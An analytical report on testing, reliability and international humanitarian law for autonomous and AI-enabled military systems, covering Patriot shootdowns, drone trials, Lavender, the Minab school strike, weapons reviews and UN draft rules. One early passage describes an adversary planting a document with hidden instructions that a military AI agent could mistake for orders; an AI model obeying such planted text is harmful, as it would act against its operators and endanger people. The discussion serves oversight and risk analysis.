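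*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices and argues that AI agents weaken all of them.

One assumption behind testing is that testers can sort situations into classes and test an example of each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two units. Moving a maintenance unit between support areas is harmless, but moving the main force's screening unit an hour before the main force goes into action leaves that force exposed. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" may try only the harmless one. Pairwise testing has the same weakness, because its list of factors and settings must capture the differences that matter.

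Another assumption is that repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process. An agent's early steps affect its later ones, so two runs from the same starting point can produce different plans. Even if each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 50 steps has only about a 60% chance of containing no error. Agents can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, but they can also build on it.

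Test results may also go out of date even when an agent's software has not changed. An agent that keeps a record of activity at sea over successive watches stores its own inferences along with the sensor reports, and this record may change its behaviour after testing. The officer who takes over may be unable to tell the inferences from the reports. The agent also chooses which sources to consult, so testers cannot list all its inputs beforehand. An enemy might plant a document containing hidden instructions, which the agent could mistake for orders.

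Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support broad claims about how such systems will behave. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Testers could measure how much results vary between runs, judge the whole sequence of steps instead of only the final answer, and enforce fixed limits while the agent works. Software outside the agent could, for example, block any order that lacks an officer's approval. They also propose giving test evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for renewing it.

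Their argument is persuasive, but it is based on reasoning about agents rather than experiments with military agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have addressed some of the gaps.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said at the CNAS launch that updates may come in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a full test takes six weeks and a new version arrives every week, the tested version will be six versions out of date by the time the test ends. A Department of Defense page on testing AI-enabled systems calls comprehensive testing and fixed configurations "unrealistic", and says testers will have to judge how far results apply beyond the test conditions.

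Contracts may leave little time for testing and risk assessment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that both typically take significantly longer than the timescales of the Pentagon's four recent contracts for general-purpose AI models.

Standard sets of test questions, called benchmarks, are quick enough to run after every update, but few cover military tasks. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. About 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the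 Department of Defense has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses.

Shanahan suggested training specialists to test updates within combat units, because sending every version back to a central facility would be too slow in a war. A unit could run a fixed set of tests within an hour and reject a version that repeats an old fault. To find a new fault, its specialists would need fresh examples from the battlefield, someone to label them correctly and time to study the failures.

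## Failures in service and which property was missing

Testing misses some faults that appear only once a weapon is in use. The best-documented case involving a weapon that can fire without human approval is more than twenty years old, and its software predates today's trained recognition models. Evidence about newer systems comes mostly from journalists and anonymous officials.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

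The Patriot is an American missile system that defends an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

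The system had classified the Tornado as an attacking anti-radiation missile. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. The command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, Aviation Week reported.

The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, reconstructs the sequence in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false radar track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare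 them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and the first one available did. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the expected target, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to the F/A-18.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, which is persuasive because the officer had never meant to fire. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces three military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. It describes a similar pattern at sea, where the US Navy at first blamed the crew of the USS John McCain for a fatal collision in 2017, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

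The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls in the Patriot's case. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

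In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because real targets were so rare, even a very low error rate was dangerous, as in the example of 1,000 vehicles. The two shootdowns of allied aircraft were one for every 20,500 allied sorties, but they made up 2 of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18%.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more to confuse it. When the US Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, the army's instructions ruled out using the automatic mode. According to Hawley, the army dropped this restriction after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, then reduced the crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.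 After the shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The main faults were therefore in robustness and supervision. Software that worked against missiles made errors in a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, and crews were neither trained to question it nor in the habit of doing so. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Explainability played a smaller part. The officer at headquarters needed to know that "ready" meant "fire" in that operating mode, and did not need an explanation of how the software classified the track. Traceability was also weak, and the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

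### The Patriot's record against missiles

The same batteries did well at the task they were in Iraq to perform, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed successes and one probable, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. By the zero-failure rule, nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. The incoming missiles were also relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

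After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, the rule would have protected aircraft while putting people on the ground at greater risk. Using one setting for both aircraft and missiles was therefore a poor choice.

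People also made identification errors in the same campaign. After a Patriot battery's radar targeted an American F-16, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figures for self-guiding drones come from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study of Ukraine's use of AI, written for the think tank CSIS. Bondar put the success rate at 10–20% for manually flown attack drones and about 70–80% for drones with autonomous navigation. At those rates, a unit would need on average five to ten manually flown drones for each hit, but only one or two with autonomous navigation.

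Jamming close to the target explains much of the difference. In most of these attacks a pilot has already chosen the target, so the figures mainly measure how reliably a drone reaches it and are little evidence of whether software could choose targets correctly. A drone that hits a wrongly chosen lorry may even count as a success. The figures are also broad estimates, published without the number of flights, the weather or the types of target.

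In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers in Ukraine's security service had stopped using the Altius in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. The Altius is a loitering munition made by the American company Anduril, which replied that setbacks are normal in weapons development and did not indicate fundamental flaws in its products. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Altius did worse than other drones under the same jamming without knowing how many were launched.

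### Drones and boats that failed in trials

Several trials in the United States and Europe failed publicly in 2025. Reuters reported that in a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software faults and human error.

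In another navy exercise off California, according to the Wall Street Journal, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software rejected commands and went idle. Idling was their fail-safe, so in a narrow sense they did what their designers intended. Idling can be harmless when one boat does it, but a whole group drifting in the dark is a hazard to other vessels, and the navy had to tow the boats in.

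The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Virtus, an attack drone made by the German company Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that it had tested the drone many times and that crashes were part of developing it. This is a poor result from a small sample. A drone with a true hit rate of 50% would miss all four targets in about 6% of such trials.

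The makers' defence is reasonable for systems still in development, because a company that tests often will have more failures to report than one that tests rarely, and a crash on a range is far better than one in a war. It is weaker once an armed force has bought the system or sent it to the front. All these failures concern reliability, mostly of flight, navigation or communication. They do not show how often software mistook a civilian object for a target, because the trials, as far as their results are public, did not measure that.

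### Lavender, a decision-support system

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The main account comes from Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

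According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then approved wide use of the lists. If the same 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were listed by mistake.

The 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. The share of all non-militants who were wrongly marked would be far lower. Gaza has more than two million inhabitants, so 3,700 errors would give a figure under 0.2%. An army that quoted only the second figure would make the error rate look about fifty times lower. The check also tested affiliation, which is not the same as being a lawful target, and a single sample does not establish the accuracy of later lists if the army changes the threshold.

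The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. These are errors of bias, caused by proxies that also fit particular groups of civilians. One officer said the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the labels also contributed to the bias.

Supervision could have caught some of these errors, but the officers said that reviewers often did little more than confirm that the target was a man. That check removes only women, so a male police officer or a militant's brother listed by mistake would stay on the list. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that reviews took only seconds.

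The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts conflict on how staff used the output, and no public inquiry has tested either. The 10% figure is the reported result of an internal check, and outsiders cannot verify it as an error rate.

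### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. The US military was using Maven, a decision-support system, in the campaign, which led many people to suspect that AI had chosen the school.

The evidence for outdated data as the cause is much stronger. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound and that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. An official and another person familiar with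 the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to a US strike.

Some people in the military had the information needed to prevent the Minab school strike. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reports that an analyst had flagged the change at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the databases were not connected. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) reports that senior commanders had also bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development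 platform.

These findings are not final. Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the investigation. Cohen's sources said that an investigator had submitted findings in April and that nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official countered that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years.

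Officials have confirmed only the general role of AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. None of this shows that Maven proposed the school, gave it a high priority or had any part in that strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in March, but no public finding has resolved the question.

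Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War, Leading to Civilian Casualties* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, states that Maven "directly contributed" to a lethal strike on a civilian target. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and its claim appears to be an inference from Maven's role in the wider campaign.

The opposite claim, that AI was not to blame, is also too strong. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes no finding that rules AI out. It relies on former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. Later reports about old data fit this account, but Maven could have taken an outdated entry from the list and moved it towards the top.

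AI may also have contributed indirectly, by speeding up targeting. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is plausible, since faster targeting leaves less time for each check, but nobody has shown that commanders would have heeded the warnings if Maven had been slower.

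On present evidence, the faults at Minab lay in outdated data and supervision. No reporting suggests that the missile missed its aim point, and explaining a model's output would not have updated the database. Protection elsewhere in the system was also weaker. NPR (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

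Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. Some targeting experts want software that checks each target against public maps and flags anomalies for a person, according to The Decoder. Such a check would probably have found the school. But commanders had already bypassed alerts from the existing platform, so another alert would help only if it blocked a strike until someone dealt with it.

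### Why these cases give no failure rate

Of the systems used in war, only the Patriot has public counts of both failures and opportunities for failure, and its failure rate depends on the denominator. Its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft are 18% of engagements or about 0.005% of allied sorties. The Defense Science Board thought that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation lower still. No error rate can be calculated for the 13,000 strikes the United States made in Iran in 38 days, because nobody has published how many mistakes there were besides Minab or how many of the strikes used AI.

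The failures that become public are also an uneven sample. An air force notices at once when an allied aircraft fails to return, but investigators may never inspect a burnt-out lorry behind enemy lines. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks ten allied vehicles and ten civilian ones, and investigators learn of nine attacks on allied vehicles and one on a civilian vehicle. From the public record, the weapon would appear nine times as dangerous to allies as to civilians, although it attacked the same number of vehicles in each group.

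Companies publicise their successful tests, journalists look for failures, and armed forces classify both. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot remains classified, and only a short summary is public. Incident databases have the same gaps, so the number of entries mainly measures press coverage. They also add errors of their own. One database, which includes The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) among its press reports, attributes the Tornado's loss to a US Air Force missile, although an army battery fired it.

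A single well-documented case can prove that a failure mechanism exists. Before April 2003, a tester might have tried the Patriot's automatic mode and standby setting separately and found that each worked as designed. The danger came from combining them with an order that did something other than what the officer meant, under a procedure that commanders had invented during the war. Testers can now look for the same fault in other weapons by checking what each routine order does in each operating mode.

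Incidents lead to fewer accidents only if the organisation acts on them. Exercises had exposed the Patriot's poor identification of friendly aircraft well before the 2003 war, and operational tests after 1991 had produced some of the same kinds of incident that later occurred in that war. The US Army has since added such cases to its training and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

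## What the law of war requires of a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain

A mistaken strike is not always unlawful. Under IHL, the lawfulness of an attack depends largely on what the people who launched it knew, what they could have found out and what care they took. If a crew destroys a lorry full of irrigation pipes by mistake, after checks that any reasonable crew would have thought sufficient, it has probably not broken the law. People who use an autonomous weapon must complete their checks before launch, when they do not yet know which vehicle it will attack, so they have to rely on what they know about the weapon.

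### The rules and whom they bind

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*).

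The precautions in Article 57 require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties, but they are also bound by custom, meaning practice that states accept as law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and the main precautions, as customary rules.

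The status of Article 36 is less certain. According to the transcript of the UN expert group's debate in September 2026, Ukraine called weapons review an "emerging standard" and noted that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews while some parties to it have none. States also disagree about what the law requires when it is unclear whether a person is a civilian. Under the Protocol, that person is presumed to be a civilian, whereas the ICRC describes the general rule as an assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

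At sea, the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians apply only to warfare that may affect civilians on land. For other operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", and most of the remaining rules come from custom and other treaties.

### The central argument, premise by premise

The legal case against using unpredictable weapons has three premises and a conclusion:

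1. An attacker must be able to direct a weapon at a military objective and limit its effects.
2. To do so, the attacker must be able to foresee how the weapon will behave in the circumstances of use.
3. Nobody can foresee how some autonomous weapons will behave in some circumstances.
4. Using those weapons in those circumstances is therefore unlawful.

The first premise follows almost directly from Article 51(4), but it is unclear what counts as one attack. If a drone carries ten small missiles, the attack could be its whole flight or each separate strike. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, commanders must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. The ICRC also lists eleven states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, that assess military advantage from an attack as a whole. That may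 be reasonable when judging proportionality, but it cannot excuse poor distinction. Even if the drone destroys nine launchers, it is still unlawful to disregard the risk to a farm lorry.

Taken literally, a duty to guarantee the effects of every possible strike would rule out almost any weapon. Elsewhere the ICRC asks only that users predict effects with a "reasonable degree of certainty", a standard people can meet.

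The second premise is sound if "foreseeing" means estimating. In the September debate, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security jointly argued that precautions and proportionality presuppose predictability, although it is not a separate legal requirement. The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and Australia wanted weapons to be "adequately" predictable and explainable.

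The ICRC compares using an opaque weapon to "blind firing". The comparison is persuasive if people cannot predict what the weapon will do, but less so if they can predict it and only cannot explain it.

The ICRC also doubts that probabilities are enough for a commander to anticipate the effects of a complex swarm. But artillery crews too know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place. A probability should be enough if testers have measured it in similar conditions and it is low enough for the place where the weapon will be used.

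There is good evidence for the third premise. Nobody could have used Shaya's radar results on familiar ground to calculate how far accuracy would fall in new scenes. However, the premise concerns a particular weapon in a particular place, and further tests there may make its behaviour foreseeable. The ICRC's view that weapons with machine learning are likely to be unpredictable is therefore too broad. Testers can measure the errors of a model that no longer changes, but not those of a model that keeps learning after launch, because the version that carries out the attack did not exist during the tests.

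This conclusion rules out a particular use of the weapon, but not necessarily the weapon itself. To ban the weapon altogether, a reviewer would have to find it indiscriminate by nature. Under the ICRC's test, a weapon can avoid that ban only if people can use it lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that even a system unable to tell civilians from soldiers could lawfully be used against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be there. The two views conflict if the owner of such a system intends to use it in both deserts and cities, but they may lead to the same answer if the owner restricts it to deserts.

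### Error rates, misses and what a commander could know

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that IHL sets no maximum error rate. A case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia showed how difficult it is to invent one. In 2011 the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target in the town of Knin as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges rejected this standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at 200 metres.

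Courts can still find a weapon too inaccurate for a particular place. The same tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, of crimes that included rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. At the range from which his forces fired, the rockets could land about a kilometre off target. The judges did not need a general error rate to find that the rockets could not hit specific targets in the city.

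Ordinary weapons also miss, which is another defence offered for autonomous ones, but a bomb that misses usually lands near the point its crew chose. If nearly all bombs of that type fall within 50 metres of that point, planners can check a circle of less than 0.01 square kilometres for civilians. A drone that mislabels a lorry may attack it anywhere in its search area. If that area is a square ten kilometres on each side, it is about 13,000 times the area of the circle, and planners would have to know what was in all of it and how the model would label each object.

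The difference is not absolute, because a homing missile can also lock on to the wrong object, as the Patriot interceptor did when it hit the F/A-18. Crews are supposed to allow for this by learning what their missile's seeker might confuse with the target. People who use autonomous weapons should know at least as much about what their weapons might confuse with a target, because the software also chooses the target in the first place.

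A harder objection is that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, not on what investigators discover later. A commander who receives a good test report and has no reason to doubt it may not be at fault when the drone attacks a lorry. But that defence is much weaker if the report covers only dry ground and the commander launches the drone over snow, because the commander then knows that the evidence does not cover the attack. Finding out more, waiting for the thaw or using another weapon may be feasible precautions.

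The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides military vehicles could trigger it. If the developers knew that the drone had never flown over snow but did not pass this on, the commander may have an excuse. The state would still have to answer for its review of the weapon and for what it told its forces.

The rule on precautions can also favour using the autonomous weapon. If comparable data showed that the drone would wrongly attack fewer civilian vehicles than a crew would, the duty to choose the less harmful means would be a reason to use the drone.

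### One drone at sea, in the desert and in a city

Suppose a drone can search for either warships or missile launchers and finds 90% of them. In tests it flew past 300 civilian vessels at sea and 300 civilian vehicles in a desert without matching any of them to a target. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1% in each setting. The table shows how many matches to expect at a rate of 1%, which is only a guess for the city because the drone has never flown over one.

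| Setting | Lawful targets | Civilian vessels or vehicles | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Desert front | 20 | 40 | 18 | 0.4 | 2% |
| City | 5 | 3,000 | 4.5 | 30 | 87% |

The case for lawful use is strongest at sea. Warships are military by nature, there are few other vessels to confuse with them, and the force has tested the drone in similar conditions. The force must still take all reasonable precautions, such as checking shipping reports and ending the search before the drone can reach a busy route. It also needs to know how the model labels hospital ships, which may be too rare to appear among the 300 test vessels.

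At the desert front, using the drone may be lawful while conditions stay close to test conditions. If 500 cars carrying refugees enter the area, false matches rise from 0.4 to more than 5, and over a fifth of all matches will be false. Someone must therefore watch the roads and be able to stop the drone, or the search must be too short for traffic to change that much. Limiting the targets to launchers also helps, because a launcher does not usually become a civilian object between activation and attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike.

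In the city, almost nine in ten matches would be false even if the desert error rate held there, which nobody has checked. A commander who knows this cannot credibly claim to be directing the drone at launchers. Attacks in cities also endanger people near the target, and the commander cannot estimate how many without knowing where the drone will strike.

Article 51(4) contains no exception for urgent cases. Even if the launchers were firing at a hospital and no other weapon was available, it would not permit an attack with a weapon that the commander cannot direct at the launchers. Those circumstances would affect which precautions are feasible and how much military advantage the attack offers. Article 51(4) might not prohibit the attack if soldiers had closed a street to civilian traffic and confined the drone to it.

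The same drone would raise more problems if it attacked people. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it to mean a wish to negotiate. A soldier can also become protected within seconds by being wounded. These are good reasons to doubt that a fixed description of a target could work for people, even in a desert without civilians.

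### Does unequal error count as adverse distinction?

IHL prohibits adverse distinction, meaning worse treatment because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion or national origin. The best-known version of this ban, in Article 75 of the Protocol, protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners. It does not usually cover a driver whom a drone observes from the air, so a weapon that mislabels one community's vehicles more often does not necessarily violate it.

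The ICRC's study of customary law states the ban more broadly, as a ban on adverse distinction in applying IHL. That could cover a force that knowingly accepts weaker checks for one religious group. It is less clear whether the ban covers an unequal error rate that nobody intended or knew about.

The duty to take precautions is a firmer legal basis because it does not depend on showing discrimination. A commander who knows that a model flags farmers' pickups far more often than other vehicles cannot rely on its average false-positive rate when sending the drone over farms. Ukraine told the UN group that it regards bias mitigation as part of precautions and wanted the text to say "must", not "should". Bruun and Bo likewise think bias is especially relevant to precautions. A state that could have measured errors by district but chose not to would struggle to argue that it did everything feasible.

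### Opacity and criminal responsibility

After an unlawful strike, prosecutors have to prove what a person intended or knew. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. The Protocol refers to attacks committed "wilfully", which the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted to include recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). Whether recklessness is enough can therefore depend on the court and the charge.

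A commander's recklessness can sometimes be proved even when the model is opaque. Suppose the test report warned that the drone confuses pipes with missiles, and a commander read the warning but sent the drone over farmland anyway. The report and the briefing records would be strong evidence of recklessness, even if nobody could explain how the model had labelled the lorry the drone hit.

Opacity matters more when there was no warning. If engineers can show that the model relied on long tubes, investigators can ask whether competent testers would have tried lorries carrying pipes. They may find that the developers were careless or that the state failed, but this would not usually prove that anyone intended to attack civilians. Without the engineers' explanation, the model's opacity may protect those involved, as Kwik and van Engers warn.

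Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This doctrine, called command responsibility, is hard to apply to a drone because a drone cannot commit a crime. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) warns against using the term "command responsibility" in ways that depart from international criminal law. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific institute proposed that states keep operational logs good enough for investigators to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. Such logs would often help a prosecution more than an explanation of the model's output would, especially if they also recorded who set the search area and which warnings that person had received.

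### When an update requires another review

Article 36 refers to new weapons, but a software update can change what an existing weapon attacks. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again whenever a modification alters its function or effects, including through machine learning. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* similarly argues that someone has to determine when changes effectively produce a new weapon.

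A full review of every update would be impractical if new versions arrived weekly, and correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen should not require one. At the UN, the United Kingdom proposed requiring reviews of modifications with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. It said reviewers already know this standard. Mozambique also preferred a test of material effect to one of "substantial" impact.

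Whichever word states choose, reviewers must look beyond average performance. Suppose an update raises the share of launchers the drone finds from 90% to 94%, but also raises its false-positive rate for farm lorries from 1% to 3%. This triples the risk to the farmers, even though the developers may regard the update as an improvement. A force could set margins in advance and require another review if an update exceeds any of them. Moving the drone to an environment the first review did not cover should also lead to another review, even when the software is unchanged.

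### Using test results to set conditions

Article 36 does not specify how a state should determine whether a weapon is lawful, as the ICRC points out in its guide to weapons reviews. A reviewer could begin with where the force intends to use the drone and against which targets, then ask for the test results in each set of conditions.

For each set, the reviewer needs to know how high the error rate could be as well as the rate testers observed. In the desert, 300 passes without a false match are consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 1%. With 40 civilian vehicles in the search area, that could mean up to 0.4 false matches per mission on average. If the reviewer wanted no more than 0.05, the drone could search only areas with five or fewer civilian vehicles. Alternatively, the developers could complete 2,400 passes without a false match, which would lower the upper bound to 0.125%.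 The 0.05 limit is a judgement about acceptable risk, not a figure from the law. Both bounds assume that the passes are independent.

The reviewer could then approve the drone only for certain uses, for example searching for launchers in dry desert, in daylight, for up to 30 minutes, with no more than five civilian vehicles in the area and with the tested software version. Such an approval fits the words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36, which imply that a weapon's lawfulness can vary with its use. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* supports a related practice, in which armed forces initially certify only some of a system's capabilities and continue testing the rest. It also cautions that suitable settings are harder to identify for AI-enabled weapons than for conventional ones.

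Writing conditions into a weapon's approval does not guarantee restraint. Software can enforce the time limit, but a commander may not have a reliable count of civilian vehicles. Armies can also relax restrictions after a success, as the US Army did with the Patriot's automatic mode after 1991. A useful approval would therefore state who can change its conditions and what evidence they need. Outsiders may never see the approval, because even the United States, which discloses its review process, does not publish its reviews of particular weapons.

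### Whether existing law is enough

According to *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), states agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but disagree on whether it is sufficient. Russia and the United States are among those that have argued that a new treaty is unnecessary. Their position has some force, because if the central argument is sound, Article 51(4) already forbids launching the drone in the city, and a treaty repeating that prohibition would add little for a commander who intends to comply.

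The ICRC says the draft UN ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit reflects existing law. It bases its case for a treaty more on the new limits it wants, such as restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It also argues that common rules would give developers and commanders more certainty than separate national interpretations.

That argument is strongest in cases like the desert front. One state's reviewer might accept 0.4 false matches per mission and another's only 0.05, each in good faith and under the same Article 36. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older differences over how to interpret IHL. A treaty that required weapons to be "adequately" predictable would not resolve the reviewers' disagreement. A ban on using autonomous weapons where civilians are present would settle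 the desert case, but it would also rule out some uses that might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

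## Rules and policies that states have adopted or proposed

Between 2024 and 2026 the UN expert group held 30 days of formal meetings to write "a set of elements of an instrument", which leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block wording it opposes. The drafts therefore show what states could accept on reliability, bias and explainability, and where they disagreed.

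### The December 2025 draft

Of the three problems, the GGE on LAWS draft text of December 2025 names only bias. Under the draft, states should take measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, both automation bias and "unintended bias, including bias in data sets".

The draft does not use the words reliability, predictability or explainability, but parts of it address similar issues. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Under the draft, states should also use testing, realistic simulations and training to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations. Operators should have an understandable interface, although such an interface can still show a label that nobody can explain.

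Under another provision, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would stop a drone from adding lorries to its list of permitted targets mid-flight, but might not stop it from learning to apply the label "missile launcher" more loosely, because the list would stay the same.

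Only the rule on anticipating effects is worded as a prohibition. The measures on testing and bias are worded with "should", in a section that describes them as additional to states' legal obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, asked the expert group to delete that description so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules.

### The dispute over four words

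By July 2026 the chair's draft had gained a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC urged states to keep it, arguing that this paragraph and the rule on anticipating effects together put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

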